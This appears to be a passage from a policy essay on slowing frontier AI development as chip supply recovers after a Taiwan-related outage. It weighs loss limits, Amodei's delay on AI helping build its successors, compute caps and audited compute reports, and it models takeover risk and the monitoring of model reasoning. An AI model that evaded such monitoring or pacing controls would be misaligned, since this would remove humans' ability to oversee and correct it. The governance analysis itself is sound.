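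Cooperation between the United States and China is fragile even in peacetime. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the head of Anthropic welcomes a hotline on which the two countries can report AI incidents, and wants further coordination on safety along with strict export controls. A war over Taiwan would probably end this coordination but leave the export controls in place. Cooperation might survive a blockade that ended in a settlement, and shared alarm about the crisis could even strengthen it.

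The damage from a recession would be less visible. Safety research brings in little revenue, so a company short of money would be tempted to cut it first, and nonprofit research groups would probably receive fewer donations. An earthquake or a short blockade would leave safety researchers in a better position than a war or a deep recession, but chip production would also recover sooner, so the researchers would gain less time.

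### Could anyone pace the restart?

Governments and labs could keep some of the late months by slowing the rebound. They could start with the supply of new chips. Barnett describes a system in which only monitored data centres receive new chips. Governments could set it up before the first deliveries because there would be so few factories to watch. This would be harder if the outage had prompted many countries to build their own factories.

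Any existing limit on training compute would need revising. If algorithms became nine times as efficient during the outage, a limit set beforehand would allow models with nine times as much effective compute as intended.

Pachocki's proposal of November 2026 avoids this problem. It sets a limit on pretraining loss (how badly a model predicts text), which falls as either chips or algorithms improve. Developers would agree not to go below that limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour better. One possible condition for going lower would be a successor to today's monitoring of a model's written reasoning.

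However, pretraining loss does not fully measure what a model can do. Kaplan, who also wants to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight, points out that it ignores the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. It also reports Anthropic's concern that a limit on pretraining would push labs towards reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and give them time to find better training methods. After an outage, labs that had reached the limit could use their new chips for reinforcement learning and the search for better methods.

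The measure is also hard to apply fairly. Davidmanheim objects that Anthropic's models split each word into more pieces than OpenAI's do, which makes their loss per piece look lower. Larsen, Lifland and Westover warn in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026) that developers could cheat, for example with a model that never used the letter Z, which would predict ordinary text badly but could still be extremely capable. They think a loss limit would do some good, though less than other ways of slowing AI.

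Amodei's "speed limit" applies to the use of AI in building its successors. Anthropic now waits 14 days before letting a new frontier model help improve the next one, and the wait could grow (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*, 2026). Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days (Parekh, *AI*, 2026). If a lab produced a new model every six months, a 14-day wait would take up less than a tenth of that time, and a 90-day wait about half.

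Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic has also put off pretraining its next model until at least January 2027. Amodei calls the delay of at least six weeks "very substantial". It is about as long as the total delay from a two-year outage followed by a full recovery, though Anthropic's delay affects only one company.

Longer waits have a drawback in Gan's model. A 21-month lag on the AI models that labs use for research slows takeoff mostly near the end, when the models in use are most dangerous. If safety research achieves nothing, the lag raises the probability of catastrophe by 16.8 percentage points. Otherwise, the lag's effect ranges from a 12-point rise to a 36-point fall, depending on how safety research works.

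A cap on the share of compute that goes into capability research would limit the rebound more directly. Larsen and Dean propose a cap of 15% from January 2027, and roughly estimate that it would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They do not expect this to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to negotiate something more lasting. The cap would also suit the recovery from an outage, though they do not propose it for that purpose. If labs cut the share from 64% to 15% over the first year of a full recovery, compute for capability research would grow about 2.4-fold that year, close to its normal rate, instead of tenfold. The total stock of compute would still more than triple in the second year, so governments would have to lower the cap again to keep growth at its normal rate.

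Enforcing the cap would require checking what the chips were doing. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that nearly every way of slowing AI, short of switching off the chips, requires audited reports on how companies use their compute. Auditors would also need to know what counts as capability research. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) favors a definition that includes some harmless work over one that lets companies relabel capability research as something else. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a snapshot of how the company divides its own compute, so such reports are at least possible.

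Many critics don't trust the industry to set its own pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Amodei's company was winning the race when he called for everyone to slow down. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports several of Amodei's proposals but considers even Anthropic's standard of safety "woefully inadequate". The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* stresses how hard it would be to get all the leading developers to agree. Agreement would be even harder after an outage, because customers would be waiting and each lab would fear that its rivals would install chips first.

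Competition with China would limit how long a slow restart could last. Gan caps the delay at 12 months, the AI Futures Project's estimate of how long a rival would need to catch up. In the calendar, American labs are already 11 months behind schedule when the factories reopen. Huawei's separate supply chain would have kept producing chips during the outage, but Chinese labs also use chips from Taiwan and would have lost time too.

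With less time, safety research would have to be more productive. In Gan's scenario, keeping the monthly danger under a strict ceiling means cutting the hazard of the final model 57-fold, which would take more than 17 months even if every chip were used for safety research. With 12 months of delay added to an 18-month takeoff, no policy can guarantee staying under the ceiling unless safety research is at least 57% as productive as Gan assumes. If the outage had used up all 12 months before takeoff began, and researchers had learned nothing useful in the meantime, safety research would have to be at least about 95% as productive as Gan assumes.

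Slowing the use of new chips could also create the hardware overhang that the outage had avoided. If labs stopped at a loss limit while TSMC kept delivering, chips would pile up in data centres as they would during a deliberate pause, and would all become available at once if the agreement collapsed. Governments could prevent this by slowing deliveries instead, but they would have to ask TSMC and its customers to accept a longer shortage just as production had returned.
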